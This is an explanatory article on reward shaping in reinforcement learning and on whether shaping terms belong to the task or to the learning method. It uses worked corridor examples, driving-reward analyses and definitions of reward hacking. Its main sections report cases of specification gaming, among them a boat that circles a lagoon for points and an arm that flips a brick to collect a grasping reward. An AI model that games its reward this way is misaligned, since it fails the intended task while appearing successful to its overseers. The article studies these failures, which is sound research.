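# Reward shaping and problem specification: does shaping belong to the objective or to the solution method?

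## Reinforcement learning, its reward function and what shaping adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward, without being shown the right action. Reward shaping adds further rewards so that the agent learns faster. For example, a robot learning to fetch a cup might receive a small reward each time its hand moves nearer to the cup. The agent receives these extra rewards combined with the reward for finishing the task, as a single number, so it is not obvious whether they belong to the statement of the task or to the method for learning it. Researchers have given different answers.

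### States, actions, returns and values

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lists its five parts: a set of states; a set of actions; the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action; a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1; and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to the move from state s to state s′ by action a. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.

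A corridor of four cells is about the smallest useful example. The states are the cells, numbered 0 to 3 from left to right, and the actions are left and right. The agent starts in state 0, where moving left leaves it in place. Entering state 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and every other move gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

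A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. The return is the total reward that the agent collects from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In the corridor, the policy "always go right" earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. An agent that takes longer to reach the goal has a lower return because later rewards are discounted more, and one that never reaches it has a return of 0.

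Where chance enters, the same policy can give different returns on different runs, and the comparison is between expected returns. The value function V(s) of a policy is its expected return starting from state s. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s once and following the policy afterwards. The two fit together in one equation:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

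In the corridor, the best attainable values of states 0, 1 and 2 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. In state 2, stepping right has a Q-value of 1. Stepping left has a Q-value of 0.81 because it leads to state 1, whose value of 0.9 is discounted by one step. An agent that has the best policy's Q-values can act optimally just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Many learning algorithms estimate these Q-values from experience.

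### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

The reward in the corridor is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. Sparse rewards are easy to write down, since the designer only has to recognise success, but they are hard to learn from for two separate reasons.

The agent's first problem is exploration. Until it enters state 3 for the first time, it receives only zeros, so its estimates give it no reason to prefer either direction. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step needs 12 steps on average to reach the end of this corridor. If the corridor is 100 steps long instead of three, the average is 10,100. Most tasks are much harder to explore than a corridor. Laud (2004) points out in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a state, so an agent that wanders at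 random may never reach the goal.

Even when an agent receives a reward, it still faces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of many earlier actions deserve the credit. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of a soccer player who receives credit or punishment only after a goal, which follows a long sequence of actions. The same problem occurs even in the corridor. Suppose that all Q-values start at zero and that the agent corrects each one by looking one step ahead, as the simplest form of the Q-learning algorithm does. When the agent first reaches the goal, the estimate for stepping right in state 2 rises and no other estimate changes. The estimate for stepping right in state 1 can rise only on a later visit, and the one for state 0 later still.

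Laud measures this kind of difficulty by the "reward horizon", roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. In a game of backgammon where the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, all the feedback comes at the end. As the delay grows, the agent may need exponentially more experience to form a reliable estimate. Laud argues that shaping helps by shortening the horizon.

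### True reward, shaping reward, shaped reward

The objective is what the designer wants achieved, stated in a form that ranks policies from better to worse. A true reward is a reward function whose expected total ranks policies in the same order. Wiewiora (2017) remarks in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* that a problem usually has an obvious natural reward, such as a win or loss in a game or the profit in a financial problem. A shaping reward, F, is a reward that the designer adds to the true reward, R, to make learning faster or easier. The learner receives the sum, R′ = R + F, which is called the shaped reward.

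*Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a course at Edinburgh, uses chess as an example. It starts from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, then adds what it calls breadcrumbs, which are rewards of 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. The first set of numbers is the true reward, at least for a designer who cares only about the result of the game, and the breadcrumbs are the shaping reward.

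The objective and the true reward are not quite the same thing, because some objectives have no true reward. Abel and Herrmann's example is the instruction "always go in the same direction", where any direction will do. If a reward function made both "always left" and "always right" optimal, left and right would both be best actions in every state. A policy that went left in some states and right in others would then be optimal too, but the instruction rules that policy out. In the corridor, by contrast, if the designer wants the agent to reach state 3 as soon as possible, the reward of 1 on arrival, with the discount, is a true reward.

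Laud calls R the "native" reward and describes the result of adding F as a new decision process, M′, which has the same states, actions and transitions as the original process M and differs only in its rewards. Any ordinary algorithm can run on M′ as if it were a separate problem. In Laud's account, shaping succeeds when M′ is easier to learn than M and still has the optimal policy of M. Adding F does not by itself guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

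### From animal training to a bicycle

The word "shaping" comes from psychology. In 1943 the behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner began training pigeons to guide missiles. *Functional equation modeling of adaptive operant-control systems via Matkowski fixed point theory* recounts that he used food to reward behaviour that approximated what he wanted, and made the rewards more specific as the birds came closer to it. Laud gives the example of an animal in a box with a lever that releases food. A trainer can wait for the animal to press the lever by accident, or build the habit faster by feeding it when it approaches the lever.

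Skinner raised his standard as the pigeons improved, so a clumsy approximation that earned food on the first day would not earn it later. Reward shaping in its plain form instead uses a fixed function F, which gives the same reward for an approximation on the millionth step as on the first.

Roboticists took up shaping in the 1990s. Lu and colleagues mention a robot that Gullapalli and Barto trained in 1992 to press keys on a keyboard, Dorigo and Colombetti's 1994 work on robots with animal-like behaviour, and a group of mobile robots to which Matarić gave intermediate rewards in 1994 while they learned to forage. The term was somewhat loose and covered more than reward shaping. *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (Randløv, 2000) applied it to changes in the physics of a task, and its title does not mention added rewards.

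Later writers keep returning to the bicycle experiment in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). An agent had to balance on a simulated bicycle, and then had the harder task of riding it to a goal while staying upright. The agent learned online, meaning while riding, with the algorithm Sarsa(λ), which estimates action values from the actions the agent actually takes.

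Klassen quotes their account of what went wrong at the start. In the first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around the starting point. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote. The bicycle collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away, so each lap ended with a net gain in reward and could be repeated.

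This account of some early runs shows that circling earned reward, but not that it was the best possible policy under that reward, since a learner can also get stuck on a mediocre habit. Klassen's toy version shows how circling can earn the most. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so the pair leaves the agent 1 ahead. Because the example has no discounting, enough repetitions will outweigh the 100, or any other finite reward for reaching the goal.

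### The corridor with a bonus

Discounting limits what an endless loop can earn, and one might hope that it removes the problem. It does not. Take the four-cell corridor again, with its discount factor of 0.9, and add a bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right. The straight walk now earns 0.5, then 0.5, then 1.5, and its return is

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 2.165

The agent has another option. It can walk to state 2, step back to state 1, step forward to 2, and carry on like that for ever. The steps back earn nothing and the steps forward earn 0.5 each, which gives

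0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9³ × 0.5 + 0.9⁵ × 0.5 + … = 0.5 + 0.45 / 0.19 ≈ 2.87

The table adds two policies of a more hesitant kind, which go back and forth between 2 and 1 a few times and then finish. (Strictly, these need a memory of how many times they have turned round.)

| Behaviour from state 0 | Return under the true reward | Return under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 2.165 |
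| One turn back, then the goal | 0.656 | 2.299 |
| Ten turns back, then the goal | 0.098 | 2.783 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 2.868 |

The shaped reward ranks these four behaviours in exactly the reverse of their true order. In state 2, the bonus raises the Q-value of going right from 1 to 1.5 and that of going left from 0.81 to about 2.37, making left the better choice. Going back and forth is optimal under the shaped reward, so a learner that solves the shaped problem perfectly never finishes the task. More training or a better algorithm would not help, and would probably bring the failure on sooner.

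If the bonus is below about 0.27, it draws the agent to the right and the straight walk remains the best policy in this corridor. That threshold depends on the discount factor, and it falls to about 0.02 when the discount factor is 0.99. A designer can work out the threshold by hand for a corridor but would have to guess it for a bicycle. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way of constructing the bonus, called potential-based shaping, that leaves the best policy unchanged without requiring such a guess.

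### Two descriptions of the same failure

There are two ways to describe what happened in the corridor. Ng and colleagues speak of "bugs" in reward shaping procedures, a word that suggests the task was clear enough but the designer built a poor learning aid for it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) attributes failures of this general kind to designers misspecifying the reward function, which suggests that the problem itself was stated wrongly. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, likewise lists "misalignment by shaping" among the topics of a lecture on specification.

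The disagreement is about where to draw the line between the problem specification and the solution method. The problem specification is everything that defines the task independently of how anyone solves it: the environment, the true reward, the discounting and the rules for ending an episode. The solution method is everything the designer chooses to find a good policy for that specification, such as the algorithm, its settings and its starting point. There are three main answers to where the bonus of 0.5 belongs.

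If shaping is seen as part of the solution, the reward of 1 at state 3 defines the task, and the bonus is advice to the learner that belongs with the algorithm. If shaping is seen as part of the specification, the task is whatever the total reward makes optimal, so a designer who adds the bonus has set a different task. If the whole reward is seen as a training instrument, both the bonus and the reward of 1 are means of producing an agent that behaves as the designer wants, and neither defines the objective.

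## The view that shaping is part of the solution

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) most directly states the view that shaping belongs with the learning algorithm. It describes reward shaping in reinforcement learning (RL) as "part of an RL solution", so a designer who adds shaping does not change the problem. *Shaping Proto-Value Functions via Rewards* (2015) likewise describes shaping as an improvement to the algorithmic part of the agent.

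This view is about how to classify shaping, and it allows that shaping can do a great deal of harm. Knox and colleagues warn that a shaping reward can make a catastrophic policy optimal for the learner. It can also speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, without the designer noticing. In the corridor example, someone who holds this view would say that the task never changed, that the agent going back and forth scores 0 on it, and that the bonus was a bad method. A badly chosen step size, which sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates, can also ruin learning, and nobody concludes that it changed the task.

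### What to achieve and how to achieve it

The advice in standard textbooks also supports this view. Knox and colleagues summarise it as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." They quote Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which recommends, as a general rule, building a performance metric around "what one actually wants to be achieved in the environment" rather than around how one thinks the agent should behave. Sutton and Barto's standard text on reinforcement learning gives almost the same advice, and adds that the initial policy or initial value function is a better place for a designer's knowledge of effective behaviour.

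By this rule, the rewards for capturing chess pieces do not belong in the true reward. An agent that captures the queen, both bishops and five pawns but loses the game gets 1.4 for the captures and −1 for the loss. Its total of 0.4 is more than it would get for a draw without captures.

The corridor shows why it matters where the designer puts a hint. Suppose the designer believes that right is the better direction and expresses this through the starting Q-values, with 0.5 for stepping right in every state and 0 for stepping left. An agent that follows its highest estimate walks straight to the goal on its first attempt. Suppose also that it replaces each estimate with what it finds one step ahead. Its estimates for stepping right then change as follows:

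| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one walk | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| After two walks | 0.405 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After three walks | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The last row holds the correct values, and nothing is left of the initial 0.5. If the hint had been wrong, the agent would have needed some random exploration to discover it, but its experience would have corrected the estimates in the end. A bonus of 0.5 in the reward works differently. Every step to the right really does pay 0.5, so no amount of experience will correct it. (Potential-based shaping is an exception, since Wiewiora proved in 2003 that it is equivalent to a choice of starting values.)

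Taken strictly, the textbook advice rules out shaping, and Knox draws that conclusion in his lecture: "in general, don't shape rewards". The thesis that shaping is part of the solution is a little more permissive. It lets a designer give the learner a hint through the reward, provided the designer keeps the hint in a separate function and leaves it out when judging the result. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the agent trains on R + F and the researcher evaluates it on R alone.

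### Reasons for keeping the problem fixed

Knox and colleagues state their thesis while criticising what they call trial-and-error reward design. A designer writes a reward function, trains an agent, watches what it does, and keeps altering the reward function and retraining until the behaviour looks right. Knox and colleagues object in principle to adjusting a problem to benefit a candidate solution. For example, if the agent in the corridor cannot find state 3, the designer could move the reward of 1 to state 1. The agent would soon learn to reach state 1, which is not the task anyone wanted done.

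They also object on practical grounds that a designer who works this way fits the reward function to one algorithm and, they suspect, to fairly short training runs. The same function is then used in longer runs or other tasks, where nobody has checked its effects. Knox reports in his lecture that later experiments found this kind of overfitting.

Knox and colleagues still accept two kinds of trial and error. A designer may tune a shaping function by experiment, just as one tunes a step size, because it belongs to the solution. A designer may also revise the true reward if watching the agent changes their understanding of what they want, for example because the agent wins in a way they object to. Slow learning is not a good reason to revise the true reward.

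A fixed problem also lets researchers compare algorithms. Suppose one team trains an agent in the corridor with the bonus and reports a return of 2.87, while another trains without it and reports 0.81. The first agent has the higher return but never reaches the goal. Knox and colleagues point out that even when both teams use the same reward function, the comparison favours whichever algorithm the designer used while tuning that function.

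This argument only partly supports the thesis. A fair comparison requires the same standard for every algorithm, and a shaped reward could be that standard if researchers fixed it beforehand. Under the solution view, researchers can also give each algorithm whatever shaping suits it best and still compare the results on the true reward.

Keeping the two functions apart also helps a designer find out what went wrong. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting both the true return and the shaped return, and Knox suggests plotting the two against each other to detect overfitting. Roughly, a designer could read them like this:

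| Shaped return | True return | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The learner, which is failing to maximise what it receives |
| High | Low | The shaping reward |
| High | High, but the designer dislikes the behaviour | The true reward |

The agent that goes back and forth in the corridor belongs in the middle row. A designer who saw only its shaped return of 2.87 would think training had succeeded. In a harder task, the designer will not know how high either return could go, and so will have to judge what counts as "high" or "low". It is easier to recognise when the true return falls while the shaped return keeps rising.

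*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) shows why this separation matters in an experiment. The experimenters deliberately created a gap between the agent's reward and the true objective to measure how well a remedy works against it. They also wanted to reward the agent frequently for its position, but a carelessly chosen bonus could have created another gap, of unknown size. They used potential-based shaping so that the bonus would not interfere with the measurement.

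### A collision penalty that rises with skill

The remaining argument is that a specification should not change as the learner improves, and collisions are the main example. A designer who wants a car fit for real roads has to penalise crashes heavily. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a heavy penalty may stop the car from learning to drive at all, because the algorithm correctly learns that its current policy is too dangerous and gets stuck on not moving.

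Some invented numbers show how this happens. Let a completed trip earn 1, staying parked earn 0 and a crash cost 10,000, with no discounting. A policy that crashes on a fraction q of its trips has an expected return per trip of

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10,000

and driving beats staying parked only if q is below 1 in 10,001.

| Crash rate | Expected return from driving | Driving beats parking if the penalty is below |
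|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 2 | −4,999.5 | 1 |
| 1 trip in 10 | −999.1 | 9 |
| 1 trip in 100 | −99.0 | 99 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | −9.0 | 999 |
| 1 trip in 20,000 | 0.5 | 19,999 |

A beginner that crashes on every other trip does better by staying parked, but then it gets no driving experience to learn from. Writing a crash penalty of 0.5 into the reward function would make the beginner drive, but it would be absurd as a statement of the task, because it ranks a car that crashes on half its trips above one that stays at home. The low penalty also stops being useful once the car has some skill, since going from one crash in 1,000 trips to one in 20,000 would raise the expected return by only about 0.0014.

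So the best penalty for learning depends on how well the car currently drives. Knox and colleagues hold that the true reward must not depend on this, because the true reward is part of the task specification. They propose setting the true penalty at the level appropriate for real roads and training the learner with a smaller penalty that rises gradually to the true value as the driving improves.

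This fits the formula R′ = R + F. The true reward R penalizes a crash by 10,000. If the current weight is w, the learner should receive a penalty of only w, so the shaping reward F has to add back 10,000 − w. On its own, F is a reward for crashing, which no designer would include in a statement of what they want. It makes sense only as a temporary way to soften the penalty early in training. When w reaches 10,000, F is zero and the learner receives the true reward. Knox and colleagues conclude that policy invariance holds from then on.

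That conclusion concerns which policies are optimal at the end of training and does not guarantee that the learner will find one. If the weight rises faster than the car's skill, parking becomes the better choice again. For a car that crashes on one trip in 100, this happens once w passes 99.

Bahrpeyma cautions more generally that the classical guarantees assume a fixed shaping function, and that existing theory gives limited guidance on how a changing one interacts with standard parts of modern learners. One such part is replay, in which the learner trains repeatedly on stored experience. If it stored its early crashes with a penalty of 0.5, it may still learn from that penalty when w has reached 500, unless the designer recomputes the stored rewards. Knox and colleagues also mention a good starting policy as a way to avoid the parked car, and the starting policy is one of the places where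 Sutton and Barto recommend putting knowledge about how to act.

### The discount factor as a parallel case

Discounting raises the same question as shaping, and many researchers already divide discounting in the way the solution view requires. Knox distinguishes two discount factors in his lecture. The problem-side factor defines the return used to judge a policy. The algorithmic factor is a setting of the learner and is never higher than the problem-side one. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, the algorithmic factor is usually 0.99 or less. Lowering it makes learning more stable, but moves what the learner maximises further from what the task requires.

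The discounted return used in training can differ greatly from the return designers care about. Self-driving systems often work in time steps of a tenth of a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, Knox calculates, a reward 22.9 seconds away keeps 10% of its value and one 68.7 seconds away keeps 0.1%. Arrival at the end of a ten-minute drive is 6,000 steps away, so at the start it would keep less than one part in 10²⁶ of its value. With a factor of 0.999, it would keep about a quarter of 1%. People who train cars this way still value arrival. When Knox and colleagues computed the returns of whole drives under published reward functions, they assumed no discounting in the task, even though nearly all the papers discounted during training.

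Like a bad bonus, an algorithmic discount can change which policy is best for the learner. In an example from Knox's lecture, an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops. One gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 2. With a discount factor of γ, the reward of 2 is worth 2γ at the moment of choice because it comes one step later, so the agent prefers the second loop only if γ is above 0.5. If the task is undiscounted, an agent trained with a factor of 0.4 will learn the wrong loop, and we would naturally say that somebody chose a poor setting. On the solution view, the bonus of 0.5 is also a poor setting.

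The parallel is limited, though, because the discount factor of 0.9 in the four-cell corridor was part of the task. The designer wanted the agent to arrive soon, and without the factor, every policy that eventually reaches state 3 would have a return of 1, however long it took. The value 0.9 alone does not show whether the factor belongs to the task or to the learner.

Knox would avoid the ambiguity by giving a reward of −1 per step with no discounting, so that the return is the negative of the number of steps. He recommends leaving discounting out of the specification of every task that ends, partly because people do not discount outcomes exponentially. Tasks that never end are an exception, because discounting keeps their return finite.

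Time limits are similar. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the time limits in the driving papers they studied exist to make training feasible and are not part of the task. When an episode ends because time runs out, they advise including the estimated value of the state the agent had reached, as though the drive were continuing. Episodes that end in a crash or an arrival need no such estimate, because there is no further reward to count.

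### When nobody has supplied a true reward

This view assumes that there is a true reward to hold fixed. The rules of chess supply one, but driving has no equivalent, and Knox and colleagues concede that in such cases the boundary between true reward and shaping reward "is not always clear". Their list of things that may matter on a drive includes progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh these differently.

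The thesis faces a serious objection when a designer adds ten terms together in a single function and labels none of them. Saying that the shaping terms belong to the solution is then of little use, because nobody has identified them.

Under Knox and colleagues' rule about outcomes, a designer can ask whether each reward term measures something people want from the drive or rewards a way of getting it. Collisions and fuel costs are outcomes. Knox and colleagues consider steering straight and keeping far from other cars to be heuristics for driving well, so rewards for them count as shaping.

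Knox and colleagues argue that if a fuel penalty is weighted correctly, the best policy will still accelerate when that is worth doing to avoid a crash. The penalty discourages acceleration even in those cases, so it can seem to have the same fault as a bad shaping reward. But suppose that accelerating hard burns an extra 10 cents of fuel and lowers the chance of a $20,000 collision by one percentage point. Accelerating saves an average of $200 in collision costs, so the best policy is to accelerate. Fuel use and collisions are both true outcomes, and the best policy accepts a worse result on one only when a better result on the other raises the total.

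A penalty for leaving the centre of the lane works differently. Suppose a designer adds one to a reward function that already weights every outcome correctly. The car now loses reward when it moves over to give a cyclist more room, although nobody benefits from its staying in the middle. The best policy under the original function was already the best one available, so the new term can only leave that policy in place or draw the car away from it.

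This argument works for a complete and correctly weighted reward function, but designers of driving systems do not have one. Suppose the function leaves out the passengers' comfort. Sudden swerves frighten people, so a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane might stand in for comfort and improve the driving. A designer can use the test to establish that the penalty is a means, but not that the rest of the function is good enough without it.

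Some of the cases that Knox and colleagues examined are still hard to classify. They describe a system by Wang and colleagues in which one part of the software chooses a lane and another steers, and the steering part is penalised for being away from the lane's centre. One could say that staying in the lane is the steering part's whole task, which would make the penalty part of the true reward. Knox and colleagues lean towards calling it shaping, because the command is to be in the lane, not perfectly centred in it.

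They also discuss a reward by Aradi and colleagues for driving in the right-hand lane when no car is in the way. Only some US states require drivers to keep right unless they are passing. Obeying the law is an outcome on their list, so they conclude that whether this reward is shaping depends on where the car is, even though the formula stays the same.

The same reasoning casts doubt on one of their firmer judgments. They count penalties for crossing into the oncoming lane as shaping, because staying out of that lane is a way to avoid head-on collisions. But crossing into it is also illegal on many roads, and there the penalty could just as well measure a breach of the law.

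Rewarding progress towards the destination raises another problem. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the fraction of the route that it covers. A car that always stops halfway would then average 0.5, as would a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others. They would much rather use the second service. But partial progress can be worth something, since a passenger dropped near the destination may be able to walk the rest. How much of the reward measures an outcome therefore depends on the passenger, and the designer will rarely know enough about the passenger to tell.

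The test therefore requires facts about laws, passengers and the designer's aims that are not in the reward function. A designer can usually supply them, and can then write the true reward and the shaping reward as separate functions. However, Knox observes that most reinforcement-learning problems in practice have only one reward function, with the shaping already in it. The shaped reward is then the only written statement of the task. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) starts from the premise that the reward function identifies the task, so modifying it risks altering the task.

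## The view that shaping is part of the specification

If the reward function identifies the task, every term in it is part of the task, including terms the designer added only to speed up learning. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind state the broadest form of this view in *Specification gaming* (2020), where they use "task specification" to cover the main reward, any auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. Shaping rewards are auxiliary rewards, so under this definition they belong to the specification.

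"Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" defines specification gaming as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses what the designer intended. It cites a collection of around 60 examples and lists poorly designed shaping as one of the causes.

### One number for the learner

The argument starts from the fact that the learner receives the true reward and the shaping reward as a single number. In the four-cell corridor with a bonus of 0.5, it receives 1.5 for entering state 3, with no indication that 1 is the true reward and 0.5 is the shaping reward.

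Someone else could own a corridor of the same shape in which every step to the right works a pump and raises water worth 0.5. Entering state 3 is worth a further 1 but shuts the pump down. For the pump's owner, the 0.5 is part of the true reward, not a shaping reward, and the owner wants the agent to go back and forth forever. If both corridors use the same algorithm and the same random numbers, they produce the same agent, which is useless to the designer who meant the 0.5 as a hint but good for the pump's owner.

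The label "shaping" therefore has no effect on learning. If a shaping term changes which policy is best, it changes what the learner is learning to do, whatever the designer intended, and so on this view it changes the task.

A designer can still use the label "shaping" outside the learner, for instance by fading out the bonus during training or by keeping whichever saved version of the agent has the highest true return. Fading changes the rewards the learner receives, and the choice among saved versions comes after learning. In both cases, the learner still treats any bonus it receives as ordinary reward, not as a hint.

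On this view, when an agent games a shaping term, the fault is in the specification. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to misspecification of the intended task, "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". An algorithm's job is to find a policy that earns a lot of reward, and an algorithm that settles on going back and forth has done that job. Krakovna and colleagues add that gaming is a good sign for someone who only wants to test algorithms.

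This makes a bad bonus unlike a bad step size, which only stops the learner from maximising its reward. The algorithmic discount factor is a closer parallel, since it too can change which policy is best. Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve, since a weak learner may miss a loophole and stay closer to the intended behaviour.

### A boat race and a Lego brick

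In the computer game CoastRunners, boats race around a course. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms, and OpenAI researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, a boat that completes the course normally cannot score as much.

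Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, but nobody at OpenAI added them to help the agent learn. They were the game's own score, and the game's makers had placed the targets along the route, perhaps to draw players around it. This case is awkward for the view that shaping is part of the solution, because OpenAI had not written a reward for finishing the race. There was no true reward to hold fixed, and without the targets there would have been no score to learn from. The specification view does not need to divide the score into a true reward and a shaping reward, because the score was the whole written task, and the error was in that task.

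In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, because random movements almost never stack a brick. So the researchers designed intermediate rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, reasoning that it could only be there if the arm was holding it.

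During development, one version of these rewards measured the brick's height from the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised that point, and collected the grasping reward without lifting the brick.

They present the flip as an example of how hard it is to specify a final outcome, and suggest further conditions, such as requiring the top face to be above the bottom one. In Popov and colleagues' account, though, the error was in the reward for grasping, an intermediate step. This difference would matter on the solution view, because the final reward for stacked bricks was sound and only a learning aid was faulty. It would not matter on the specification view, because the arm was training on a faulty reward in either case.

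The faulty reward may not have made flipping the best policy. Under the values that Popov and colleagues published, the arm collects these rewards at every step, so a flipped brick could earn at most 0.25 per step over 150 steps, or 37.5 in an episode. They treat an average return above 100 as reliable stacking. If the flipping arm trained with those values, stacking was still the better policy under the faulty reward, and the arm had got stuck on a worse one when a better algorithm might have learned to stack.

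The same may be true of another failure they report, in which the arm did not stack the brick because it would lose the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the published values, the arm loses 0.25 in reward at each step in between and receives 1 at each step afterwards, so a learner that looked far enough ahead would let go. Blaming the specification "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm" therefore fits the boat race, where circling did score more than finishing, better than it fits the stacking task.

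### When has the task changed?

Krakovna and colleagues warn that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy. How a reward ranks the other policies also matters, because learners often stop short of the optimal one. For example, if a reward gives some credit for flipping bricks and more for stacking them, stacking is still optimal, but a learner might end up only flipping them.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare whole rankings. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. They call the two functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

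J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An agent can move up one ranking while moving down the other. If one function is the true reward and the other is a proxy, the agent can get worse at the real task as it improves on the proxy.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner's reward are an unhackable pair, because the proxy ignores the kitchen but never ranks a set of clean rooms above one the owner values more. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more to the owner.

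A true reward and a shaped reward can be compared in the same way. Take the corridor with a bonus of only 0.1 per step to the right, which is small enough to keep the straight walk optimal:

| Behaviour from state 0 | True return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 1.081 |
| Straight to the goal in one episode out of four, otherwise staying at the left wall | 0.203 | 0.270 |
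| Back and forth between states 2 and 1 for ever | 0 | 0.574 |

The straight walk ranks first under both rewards, but the other two behaviours rank differently. A learner that has not yet found the best policy could improve its shaped return by switching from a policy that sometimes reaches the goal to one that never does.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such disagreements are almost unavoidable. If the agent may follow any policy, including ones that act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it preserves the ranking, but an ordinary bonus usually does not. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not change this. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, every reward function has a different, non-trivial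 partner with which it is unhackable.

A designer can rule out endless loops by giving each bonus only once, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) cautions that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which runs the agent prefers.

If any change in the ranking of policies counts as a change of task, then almost every bonus changes the task. This supports the specification view, but it groups a bonus of 0.1, which doesn't change the best policy, with a bonus of 0.5, which makes a worse policy optimal. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", and they stress that a hackable pair of reward functions may not lead to hacking in practice.

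*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict.

In the corridor, the base policy can be an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step, which has a true return of about 0.43. The best policy under the bonus of 0.5 counts as hacking because its true return is 0, below the base, while the best policy under the bonus of 0.1 does not, because its true return is 0.81. This matches the practical difference between the two bonuses, but in other cases whether a policy counts as hacking will depend on the choice of base policy.

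### The task as evaluated and the signal as optimised

Because all these definitions compare two reward functions, defenders of the solution view can reply that "specification" can mean either the task by which people judge the agent or the signal that the agent optimises. The argument about the single number shows that shaping belongs to the signal, which nobody denies, but it does not show that shaping belongs to the task.

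According to this reply, if a definition merges the two, there is no way to say that a shaping term was wrong. If the task is whatever the learner trains on, the agent that goes back and forth in the corridor performs its task perfectly. It would also be impossible to ask whether a solution to the shaped problem M′ solves the original problem M. Bahrpeyma organises the theory of shaping around two questions, and this is one of them.

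Researchers who study misspecification rely on the same separation. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) built small test environments, each with a performance function that the agent cannot see. They call it a specification problem when this hidden function differs from the reward the agent observes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) keeps this distinction when testing language models in these environments.

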